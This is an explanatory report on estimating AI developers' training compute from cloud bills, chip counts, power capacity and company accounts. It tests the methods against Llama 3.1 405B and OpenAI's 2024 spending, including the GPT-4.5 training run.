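# Estimating a developer's training compute from financial and infrastructure evidence

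## How spending, chips and electricity are converted into training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce one AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The largest current models take more than 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and compute accounts for much of a model's cost. The European Union's AI Act also ties legal duties to it. A developer can get the figure from its own logs, but outsiders have to estimate it from evidence such as a leaked cloud bill, a line in a company's accounts, a chip order, or the electricity supply of a building full of chips.

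Analysts estimate training compute from spending, chips and electricity because developers now disclose less about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model), dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most compute-intensive models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 possible disclosures and found an average score of about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, with training compute among the most opaque topics. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, since many of its indicators were rewritten between editions, but some of it is due to companies disclosing less. For example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6e23 FLOP) and energy use in 2024,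 but neither in 2025.

The obvious ways to cross-check an estimate have also become scarcer. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that ten of the 13 companies disclose none of the key environmental information, so outsiders can't work back from a published energy figure to those companies' training compute. Of the seven startups in the index, only three name who supplies their computers.

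### Four quantities under one name

"Compute" can mean four different things in this field, and a good share of bad estimates come from sliding between them.

A developer's stock of available chips is the number it can use on a given date, whoever owns them. Analysts usually measure this stock in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, which was the most common AI chip for some years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres, calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

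The total compute a developer uses in a year is a flow, made up of inference and R&D compute. Inference is running finished models for customers. R&D compute covers experiments, failed attempts, generating training data, and training the models that are eventually released. The final training run, which produces a released model, is only one part of R&D compute. Wan and colleagues sensibly keep separate indicators for compute in the final run and compute including R&D, because a company could truthfully report either, and one figure might be several times the other.

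Most of the public evidence concerns the first two quantities. Most of the interest is in the last one.

### The formula and its two entrances

For a run on known hardware the arithmetic is short:

**FLOP = chips × seconds × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation**

Epoch AI illustrates the conversion from chip time to compute with ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI image model. OpenAI's blog post put the training at roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip rated at 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 2,500 V100-days by 86,400 seconds per day, that rated speed and a utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch AI had to guess the number format and the utilisation.

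Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a run turns into useful model arithmetic. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. BLOOM, an open model with published training details, ran at 150 trillion operations a second per chip on chips rated at 312 trillion, a utilisation of 48%. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, but the evidence is limited. In a separate analysis of 63 frontier models, Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22. Utilisation also doesn't account for time when a chip is paid for but not used for the run. A developer may pay for a chip for a month but leave it idle for a week or give it to another team, so the formula is correct only if it counts just the hours the chip spent on the run.

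Outsiders rarely know the chips and seconds directly. They come in from one of two sides.

**GPU-hours = spending ÷ price per GPU-hour**

**chips = IT power ÷ watts per installed chip**

A GPU-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. Cloud providers usually set their prices per GPU-hour. IT power is the peak power draw of a data centre's computing equipment, excluding cooling.

A developer that spent $100 million renting H100s at $2 an hour would get 50 million H100-hours, or 1.8e11 chip-seconds. An H100 has a rated speed of about 9.9e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation the total is about 7e25 FLOP. The $2 price is only a reasonable middle value. Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 in an analysis of OpenAI's spending. Prices also change over time. One-year H100 rentals cost about $3 an hour in 2023, and by August 2025 a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis put three-year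 rentals at $1.30. $100 million buys 33 million hours at $3 and 77 million at $1.30.

Training compute can also be estimated from electricity. Suppose a data centre has 100 MW of IT power and contains only H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a power draw of 1,275 W per H100 for Nvidia's standard eight-chip server, plus 14% for the remaining IT equipment, for a total of 1,453 W per chip. Dividing 100 MW by 1,453 W gives about 69,000 chips. Over 90 days, at the same speed and utilisation as before, they would perform about 2.1e26 FLOP.

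The two examples are consistent with each other. Running 69,000 chips for ninety days uses about 149 million H100-hours, which would cost about $300 million at $2 an hour. That is three times the budget in the first example, for three times the compute. An analyst who has both a cloud bill and a power figure for one developer can make the same comparison to check whether the two describe the same fleet.

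The power example also shows how much the four quantities can differ. A journalist might report that fleet as 69,000 chips. If the fleet spent the whole year on training, it could perform about 8.6e26 FLOP. The 90-day run uses a quarter of that, and only if every chip works on it. The power capacity also doesn't determine how long a run lasts. Epoch AI found that training times of frontier models grew by about 1.5 times a year from 2018, and Stanford HAI now describes leading runs of more than 100 days.

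When a developer does publish a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the hardware becomes unnecessary:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or piece of a word. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, only the active parameters count. Epoch AI prefers this method where the data are available, since it doesn't require guessing utilisation. It also doesn't depend on spending or power figures, so it is a useful check on estimates based on them. The 7e25 FLOP in the first example is consistent with a model with a trillion active parameters trained on about 12 trillion tokens.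 If the developer had announced a model a tenth of that size, trained on the same data, most of the $100 million would have to have been spent on something else.

When neither hardware nor model details are available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is the weakest of its three approaches, because better data or better methods also raise scores.

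### Precision and power

The H100's data sheet lists 3.958e15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. That figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip zeros. Most training does not use sparsity, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 1.979e15. Training in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up twice as many bits, runs at half that speed. Using the data sheet's 8-bit figure for a 16-bit run therefore overstates its compute by a factor of four.

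Sparsity is easy to correct for, but precision is harder because developers often do not state the number format. In its model database, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic when the format is unreported and the hardware supports it. In its data-centre work, however, Epoch AI writes that, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. If so, both worked examples could be too low by up to a factor of two. The error may be smaller than that because 40% of the 8-bit rating is harder to reach than 40% of the 16-bit rating. A utilisation figure is meaningful only against the rating it was measured on. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, so an easy mistake is to multiply them by 1.979e15 and then by a utilisation taken from a 16-bit run.

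The power attributed to an H100 depends on which equipment is counted. The chip alone draws up to 700 W. Including its share of the server raises the figure to 1,275 W, and including the remaining IT equipment raises it to 1,453 W. Multiplying by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by IT power, adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so the full figure is about 1,740 to 2,030 W per H100. At that figure, a facility drawing 100 MW can run 49,000 to 57,000 H100s, whereas dividing 100 MW by 700 W gives 143,000. The estimate for the 90-day run is 2.1e26 FLOP if the 100 MW is IT power, and 1.5e26 to 1.8e26 FLOP if it is facility power.

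Company announcements often give a number of megawatts without saying which kind. PUE can also be an average or a peak value. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 over 2025, but a site needs enough capacity for hot afternoons, when cooling takes more power. In its dataset of chip clusters, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the server and by an average PUE of 1.14. For an H100 this comes to about 1,450 W, the same as the earlier figure by coincidence, but it includes cooling and leaves out the extra IT equipment.

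The type of chip matters more than any of these factors except precision. Nvidia's later GB200 uses about 2,090 W installed and does the work of 2.53 H100s. A hundred megawatts of GB200s is therefore equivalent to about 121,000 H100s, about 75% more than the same power would support in H100s. To make much use of a power figure, an analyst needs a date and a likely supplier, and usually infers the chips from what was on sale about three months earlier. Analysts can also estimate the power itself from satellite images of cooling equipment, without a figure from the company.

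### Which price the money is

A dollar figure is harder to interpret than a power figure because the same chip has a purchase price, a yearly loss of value and a rental price, and reports mix them up. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful treatment, though it works in the opposite direction, from known or estimated compute to cost. It estimates that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to buy, and it attributes $40 million in costs to the training run itself. Both figures are right, even though one is 20 times the other, because the first is the full purchase price and the second is only the cost charged to the run.

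Their preferred method treats the developer as the owner of its hardware. It starts from the price of a chip, multiplies by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers, and then lets the value decline at the pace at which newer chips improve, about 28% a year. The training run bears the value lost during its chip-hours:

**cost of run ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32**

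Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of decline, which compounds to a 28% drop over twelve months. Electricity is an additional cost, calculated from the server's rated power, the average share of that power the chips draw (75% for GPUs), the PUE and the industrial price of electricity. It is a small part of the total.

The second method is to multiply chip-hours by a cloud rental price. Cottier and colleagues matched each model to its likely provider and date, and used the price for a three-year commitment by default because the quotes they requested showed that actual prices can be well below the public list. This method needs much less information than the first, but its cost estimates are about twice as high on average because rental prices also cover the cloud company's other expenses and its profit. The two methods give similar growth rates for costs,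 at 2.4 and 2.5 times a year.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the owned-hardware method for estimating absolute costs, arguing that frontier developers either own their chips or have private deals. Their own test of it is inconclusive, because it covered two models that were small even by the standards of 2024, and each method was closer on one of them. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to its training logbook, while the cloud method gave $1.5 million and the owned-hardware method $700,000. For BLOOM, they inferred a true cost of about $1.2 million, while the cloud method gave $2 million and the owned-hardware method somewhat under $1 million.

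Converting money into compute means reversing these methods, and the result depends on the price used. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which works out to about $38,000 per installed H100. The table applies that figure to $100 million under four interpretations, all assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

| What the $100 million is | Cost per H100-hour | H100-hours | FLOP |
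|---|---|---|---|
| A rental bill | $2.00 | 50 million | 7e25 |
| An owner's loss of value, at the rate of Cottier and colleagues | $1.39 | 72 million | 1e26 |
| An owner's book depreciation, spread evenly over six years | $0.72 | 139 million | 2e26 |
| The purchase price of chips that then run for 90 days | $17.50 | 5.7 million | 8e24 |

The bottom two rows differ by a factor of 24, even though the hardware is the same. The third row is relevant to company filings, because companies depreciate chips on an accounting schedule rather than by their resale value. Epoch AI assumes a six-year schedule when it reads xAI's accounts. Both depreciation rows also assume that the chips run day and night and that the $100 million excludes buildings, but total capital expenditure usually includes them. By Epoch AI's figures, land, construction and utility works account for $12 billion of the $38 billion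 that a gigawatt of IT power costs.

Estimates can also go wrong by treating promised money as money already spent. Meta signed a contract with the cloud company CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI calculated from CoreWeave's revenue breakdown by customer for the first quarter of 2026 that Meta was then paying at most $800 million a year, around a third of that average. Converting the announced sum into chips would have counted a fleet that was still mostly on order. Hardware purchases cause a smaller error of the same kind, because chips enter use perhaps half a quarter to two quarters after their sale is recorded.

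### How the errors combine

The terms in the chain are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the $100 million is a reported rental bill for everything the developer did to produce one model, accurate to within a factor of 1.2. Suppose also that the price is between $1.50 and $3 and utilisation is between 30% and 50%. If all three errors are as large as possible and push the estimate in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 2.2.

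That is too gloomy, since it takes three pieces of bad luck at once. For independent errors, the usual approach is to add the squares of their logarithms. If each input is uncertain by a factor *f* (with 90% probability), the combined factor *F* follows from

**(ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + …**

Here it comes to 1.6. The compute behind the whole project is then about 6.5e25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4e25 to 1e26.

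But the bill covered experiments as well as the final run, whose compute we want to estimate. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence comes from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's infrastructure, and none of it is later than 2022. The finances of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, provide evidence about the ratio for newer models. Dividing our estimate by Cottier and colleagues' ratio lowers it to 3e25 and widens the interval to between 1.4e25 and 6.4e25. The ratio adds more uncertainty than the bill, the price and the utilisation combined.

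In practice, estimators use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a random value for each input from its assumed range, multiplies the draws through the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimate is the band that holds the middle 90% of the results. For the simple case above, this gives the same answer as the algebra, but sampling can also handle an input that has a few distinct possible meanings. An undefined megawatt figure, for example, is either IT power or facility power, and Epoch AI treats one such figure as IT power in 90% of the draws and as facility power in the rest. Sampling can also account for correlations between inputs. Epoch AI draws a developer's spending in two successive years with a correlation of 0.5, presumably because one news outlet reported both and could have got both wrong in the same way.

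When Cottier and colleagues sampled values for the inputs to their cost estimates, the 90% interval for the cost of a training run on GPUs was 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For Google's TPUs, which have no public sale price, it was 0.2 to 5 times. The number of chip-hours, itself uncertain by a factor of three, was among the largest sources of error.

Sampling does not account for uncertainty in assumptions the analyst treats as settled. If a model assumes 16-bit arithmetic but the run used 8-bit, it will produce an interval around the wrong number. The same happens if the analyst mistakes a purchase cost for rent.

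Epoch AI's model database uses a blunter system, which may be the more honest one for this reason. Each entry carries a label that stands for a 90% interval:

- *Confident*: within a factor of 3 either way. The developer reported the value, or reported enough to compute it, or left only something like utilisation to guess.
- *Likely*: within a factor of 10. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its makers reported one V100 for one week but no number format, which could change the result fourfold.
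- *Speculative*: within a factor of 31. Here the training time and the hardware are themselves guesses from plausible ranges.

The label reflects the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure can be more reliable than its label suggests. Even so, the true value behind a Speculative estimate of 1e26 could be as far away as 3e24 or 3e27. GPT-4's entry is labeled Speculative because it relies on secondhand reports.

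The $100 million example has a calculated factor of about 2.1, which is well within the Confident band. But it would be unlikely to get that label under Epoch AI's criteria, because nobody has reported the chips, the duration or the number format, and the split between experiments and the final run comes from other companies' models. The label based on those criteria is probably a safer guide than the calculated factor, at least until a second line of evidence on the same run gives a similar estimate.

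## Llama 3.1 405B: testing the conversion on a model whose compute is known

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, can be used to test these conversions because its training compute is known and the sort of evidence an outsider would normally work from is also available. It has since fallen from second of 67 tracked models by capability to 169th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, but few developers have disclosed as much about a large model before or since.

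In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's Llama Team reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8e25 FLOP. The model is dense (it uses every parameter for every token), so the rule of six operations per parameter per token applies and gives 3.79e25 FLOP. The match is weak confirmation, because Meta may well have used the same rule.

The chip-hours are a better check. Meta's model card for the whole family, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model and, more prominently, a total of 39.3 million that includes the smaller 8B and 70B models. The technology site Notebookcheck attributed the whole total to the 405B model, overstating its chip-hours by 27%. Notebookcheck also reported 16.55 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Meta used. That figure is the amount recommended for a model of about this size, based on Meta's preliminary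 experiments.

### Why the chip-hours imply a lower utilisation

At the H100's rated 16-bit speed, 30.84 million GPU-hours could supply about 1.1e26 FLOP. Meta's figure of 3.8e25 FLOP is 35% of that. Yet Meta reports higher utilisation, with 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips in a later stage that used very long texts. In the main 16,384-chip configuration, each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, the run would have taken about 26.3 million GPU-hours, 4.5 million fewer than the model card lists.

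Interruptions account for some of the difference, because utilisation figures usually describe a job while it is running, whereas the card's hours presumably include the time lost. Over one 54-day stretch the Llama Team counted 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. Only 47 were planned. Hardware caused most of the other 419, with faulty GPUs alone causing 148 (35%, although Meta's table gives 30.1%). All the chips work in step, so one failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, so the average interruption wasted less than 17 minutes.

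The operation count may also be slightly low. The rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text, because that work depends on the text's length as well as the model's size. Nvidia counts 2.17e16 FLOP per 8,192-token sample in its benchmarking instructions for this model, about 9% more than the rule gives. With Nvidia's count, the run comes to 4.1e25 FLOP, or 38% of rated capacity. If a tenth of the hours were lost to interruptions, utilisation during the remaining hours was 42%. That closes the gap, provided Meta's own utilisation figures include attention.

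The gap could also have other causes. Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens in the long-text stage, and its description suggests that these were in addition to the 15.6 trillion. They would add 5% to the operation count before including attention, which takes much more computation in long texts. Meta then put the model through six rounds of post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, and the hours on the card may include that work. Together these explanations could account for more than the whole gap, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

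The hardware method works much less well for the smaller models in the family. The rule of six, applied with the card's figure of about 15 trillion tokens and each model's chip-hours, gives a utilisation of 25% for the 70B model and only 14% for the 8B model. Attention is a larger share of the work in a small model, which explains part of this. The rest may be inefficiency, or hours spent on something other than pre-training. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would overestimate the 405B model's compute by only 16%, but the 8B model's by a factor of almost three.

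### A blind estimate from the cluster announcement

Before July 2024 an outsider had much less to go on. In March, Meta (2024) announced two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs and said that it was using this cluster design to train Llama 3. Meta gave the exact size of each cluster as 24,576 H100s. Suppose the outsider had assumed that one cluster trained the largest model for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

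**24,576 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 7.6e25 FLOP**

This is twice the true figure. The error splits into three factors:

| Input | Assumed | Actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 24,576 | 16,384 | 1.50 |
| Days | 90 | 78 | 1.15 |
| Share of rated speed, over all hours | 40% | 35% | 1.16 |
| Combined | 7.6e25 FLOP | 3.8e25 FLOP | 2.0 |

The 78-day figure is the reported chip-hours divided by 16,384 chips. The run probably took somewhat longer, because Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it.

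The largest error came from assuming that the whole cluster worked on one model, when Meta used at most two-thirds of it for this run. The chip count itself, the only input that came from Meta, was correct. The two guessed inputs were each off by about 15% in the same direction, and the result would have been closer if their errors had been in opposite directions.

Even if the outsider had allowed for a factor of 1.5 either way on duration and 1.3 on utilisation, combining them as before would have given an interval of 4.7e25 to 1.2e26 FLOP, which misses the true value. The estimate needs a fourth input, the share of the cluster assigned to the run. If that share could be anywhere from a third to all of the chips, the central estimate falls to 4.4e25 and the interval becomes 2.1e25 to 9.1e25, which includes the true value. That range is easy to choose in hindsight, but some allowance for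 other jobs is reasonable when a company has many projects.

An outsider could also have made larger errors. Assuming that both clusters trained the model would have given 1.5e26 FLOP, four times the actual figure. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models on separate hardware with a different type of network. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would also have doubled the estimate, since Meta's utilisation figures are for 16-bit arithmetic.

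### What the run cost

At $2 an hour, 30.84 million H100-hours cost about $62 million. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* estimates the cost at $170 million, nearly three times as much. Its figure comes from Epoch AI's work on training costs, uses cloud rental prices and is adjusted for inflation.

Dividing $170 million by Meta's reported hours gives $5.51 per H100-hour, well above the roughly $3 that one-year rentals cost in 2023. At $3 an hour, the run would have cost $93 million. The $170 million estimate most likely uses a price close to the public list price. It could also be based on more chip-hours than Meta reported, since Epoch AI's team worked from training duration, chip quantity and utilisation. At $3 an hour, $170 million would pay for 57 million hours.

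Meta did not rent these chips. The run cost about $43 million, excluding electricity, by the owned-hardware method of Cottier and colleagues at the $1.39 per chip-hour calculated earlier. Buying 16,384 H100s with their servers and networking would have cost about $620 million, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38,000 per installed chip. So the cost of the run can reasonably be put at $43 million, $62 million or $170 million, and the hardware cost more than three times the highest of these.

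The $170 million figure can't be used to check Meta's compute, because it was derived from details of the training run. Dividing it by the hourly price used to produce it returns the original chip-hours, but a reader who mistakes it for an actual bill and divides by $2 per chip-hour will get 85 million chip-hours and, at 40% utilisation, 1.2e26 FLOP.

### What an electricity meter could have shown

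Multiplying the 30.84 million hours by the H100's rated 700 W gives 21,600 MWh for the chips alone. Adding the servers and cooling with the formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation* documentation gives about 1.39 kW per chip, or 43,000 MWh for the run. That figure assumes the hardware always draws its maximum power. At the 75% average draw that Cottier and colleagues assume for GPUs, the run would have consumed about 32,000 MWh.

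Meta did not publish a metered figure. The card lists emissions of 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the 405B model, but Meta seems to have calculated this by multiplying chip-hours by a fixed power and a fixed emissions factor, so it is probably not independent evidence of energy use. For all three models, dividing emissions by the product of chip-hours and 700 W gives about 0.41 tonnes per MWh. The card describes its power figure as adjusted for data-centre efficiency, yet 700 W is the chip's bare rating. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint* of training Llama 3.1, one reader pointed out that the paper linked as the method appears to be about Google.

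If an outsider mistook 21,600 MWh for the whole facility's consumption and divided it by 1.39 kW per chip, they would get only half the true chip-hours. The table converts this figure and the others back into compute, using 40% utilisation wherever the method needs it.

| Evidence | How the outsider reads it | Estimated FLOP | Ratio to Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Six operations per parameter per token | 3.8e25 | 1.0 |
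| 30.84 million H100-hours | Reported hours for this model | 4.4e25 | 1.2 |
| 24,576-chip cluster | All chips, for 90 days | 7.6e25 | 2.0 |
| $170 million | A rental bill at $2 an hour | 1.2e26 | 3.2 |
| 21,600 MWh | Consumption of the whole facility | 2.2e25 | 0.6 |

Knowing the building's power capacity alone would not have helped the outsider much. Stanford HAI puts the power needed for the run at 25.3 MW, while Epoch AI's current formula gives about 23 MW for 16,384 chips. The full cluster of 24,576 chips, which Meta housed in a single building, would need about 34 MW. If the remaining chips were busy with other work, monthly meter readings for the building would have included their power use too, and the outsider would have repeated the error in the blind estimate.

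Power readings taken every few seconds could have been much more informative. The Llama Team reports that when all the GPUs pause together, for example to save progress or because the job has stopped, the data centre's power draw can change by tens of megawatts almost at once. A detailed record might have shown when a large job started and ended and how often it was interrupted. The size of the drops in power would also have given some idea of how many GPUs were working together. At their rated power, 16,384 H100s draw 11.5 MW and 24,576 draw 17.2 MW, not counting the servers around them. Telling these two cluster sizes apart would require an assumption about how much power a waiting GPU still uses.

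With such a record, the outsider might have corrected the chip count and the duration, which together caused a 1.7-fold overestimate. They would still have had to guess the utilisation and precision, because the meter would not have shown how much of the electricity went into useful arithmetic or whether the chips were working in 8-bit or 16-bit.

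## OpenAI in 2024: from a reported cloud bill to one training run

OpenAI has published nothing like Meta's chip-hours for any recent model, so an outside estimate has to start from its spending. Its 2024 spending is fairly easy to interpret because one cloud bill covers almost all of its compute. OpenAI owned hardly any chips, and Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reports that it relied on Microsoft alone for infrastructure in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the 2024 bill was about $7 billion, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released.

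### From three reported sums to $7 billion

The Information and The New York Times reported on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. The documents put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI probably spent more than $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brings spending to $5 billion for R&D compute and $6.8 billion in total.

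Doubling the $1 billion charge to estimate 2024 spending is a guess, even if the schedule really was two years. If the charge included half of a research bill from 2023, new spending in 2024 was below $2 billion. But if OpenAI starts writing off each month's compute in that month, only a quarter of a year's steady spending reaches that year's accounts, and a $1 billion charge could reflect up to $4 billion of spending. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large either effect is. A four-year schedule, which Epoch AI also considers, would raise R&D compute to $7 billion.

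Epoch AI adds training and research spending together because OpenAI has not explained how it separates them. An analyst who treated the $3 billion labelled "training" as the cost of a single training run would get 1.5 billion H100-hours at $2 an hour, or 2.1e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. GPT-4.5, probably the largest model to come out of that year's work, seems to have taken about an eighth of that compute.

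### GPT-4.5 in GPU-hours and in FLOP

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the model's final training run from the number of chips, the duration and the rental price, because it had better evidence on the cluster and the dates than on the number of operations. It gave each input a low (10th percentile) and a high (90th percentile) value. The last column shows the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which suits a range whose uncertainty is multiplicative.

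| Input | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

**63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million GPU-hours**

**185 million GPU-hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million**

Simple averages of the same ranges would give 214 million GPU-hours and about $480 million, so the choice of midpoint alone changes the estimate by more than a fifth. If the three errors are independent, they combine to a factor of 1.9, and the 10th and 90th percentiles of the cost are roughly $200 million and $750 million. The corresponding 90% interval is $170 million to $900 million. About half of that uncertainty, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the chip count.

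The chip count is based on a Microsoft data-centre campus in Goodyear, Arizona, whose size Epoch AI worked out from satellite imagery and a third party's estimate. Epoch AI thinks the run likely began in May and ended in September, which would make it about 93 to 153 days long.

*GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster" and that the company had to train across several. These clusters may all have been in separate buildings at the Goodyear campus in Arizona, in which case the estimate stands. If some were elsewhere, the size of that campus does not limit the number of chips used.

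At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 185 million H100-hours come to 2.6e26 FLOP, seven times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At the 35% utilisation that Meta achieved over all its chip-hours, the figure falls to 2.3e26. If OpenAI trained in 8-bit, it could be as high as 5.3e26. OpenAI has not published a figure to check these against, and an outside FLOP estimate based on the same campus is only a weak check. For example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days would give 3.1e26 FLOP, which is close to 2.6e26 only because the calculation pairs the highest chip count with the shortest run.

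Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also gives two looser cost figures. A worked example uses around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and a footnote gives an expected cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. Both fall within the interval above, but the GPU-hour calculation deserves more weight because its inputs are at least visible.

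### Why the other models add so little

For OpenAI's remaining models, Epoch AI worked in the opposite direction, converting a range of FLOP to money. It included models released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. These include GPT-4o (the main model behind ChatGPT that year), Sora Turbo (which generates video) and the o-series (which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers). The costs below assume $2 an hour, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, and treat each row as a single total.

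| Models | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the middle | Cost at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP | $31 million | $14–70 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP | $4 million | $1–14 million |
| Sora Turbo | 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP | $14 million | $1–140 million |
| o-series | 1% to 30% of the compute of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | $2 million | under $1 million to $25 million |
| Other models, mostly updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | $3 million | under $1 million to $70 million |

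The middle values add up to about $55 million. According to AIgazine's *OpenAI spent 7B on compute in 2024*, Epoch AI's own breakdown is $80 million for these models, $400 million for GPT-4.5 and $4.5 billion for all other R&D. The $80 million figure is higher, probably because the ranges are lopsided. Sora Turbo's range extends $13 million below its middle value but $126 million above it, so a simulation that samples the whole range will tend to produce a larger total than the sum of the middle values.

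The hundredfold range for Sora Turbo is almost useless as an estimate of that model, but it matters little here because the question is what share of the $5 billion went to final training runs. If every row in the table were at its high end, the total would be about $320 million, or $480 million at $3 an hour. Adding the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 (100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 an hour) brings the total to $1.7 billion, a third of R&D compute spending. So if the $5 billion is about right, most of that spending went to something other than these final runs, even if every guess was far too low.

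The rest went to experiments, trial runs before the large ones, and unreleased models. It may also include final runs that Epoch AI's dates miss, because a model that OpenAI trained in late 2024 but released after March 2025 counts as research here. But some of GPT-4o's cost may belong to 2023. These timing errors would matter only if the missing runs were very large. To raise the share for final runs from 10% to 20% of R&D compute, the missing runs would have to cost as much as everything Epoch AI counted.

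Ten percent is also far below what older evidence would suggest. Cottier and colleagues' median ratio of development compute to final-run compute is 2.2. Applied to the whole $5 billion, that ratio would give $2.3 billion for final runs, nearly five times Epoch AI's figure. However, the ratio describes single models, so it does not cover a company's abandoned projects.

### Later evidence on the bill

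The September 2024 documents had to project the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI's main check was that OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in revenue and lost a lot of money, which is consistent with more than $6 billion of compute. This check is loose, since $5 billion or $8 billion would have fit equally well.

Much better evidence came out in June 2026, when Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified. OpenAI has not published the accounts, so Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* labels the numbers "reported, not filed".

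| | 2024 | 2025 | Of which paid to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | – |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion |
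| Total costs | $12.48 billion | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion |

The revenue projection was right, but cost forecasts could be badly wrong. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* (2024) cites a 2024 estimate by The Information that OpenAI's operating expenses could reach $8.5 billion that year. The audited total was almost 50% higher, although some of the gap may be stock-based pay and other costs that a forecaster would leave out.

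The accounts don't list compute separately, but they narrow the range. The $7.81 billion spent on research and development includes salaries, so it is a ceiling on R&D compute if OpenAI charges research compute to the year in which it uses it, as American accounting rules generally require. Epoch AI's $5 billion figure is 64% of that ceiling. The $7 billion implied by four-year amortisation would leave only about $800 million for salaries and all other R&D expenses, which is hard to believe.

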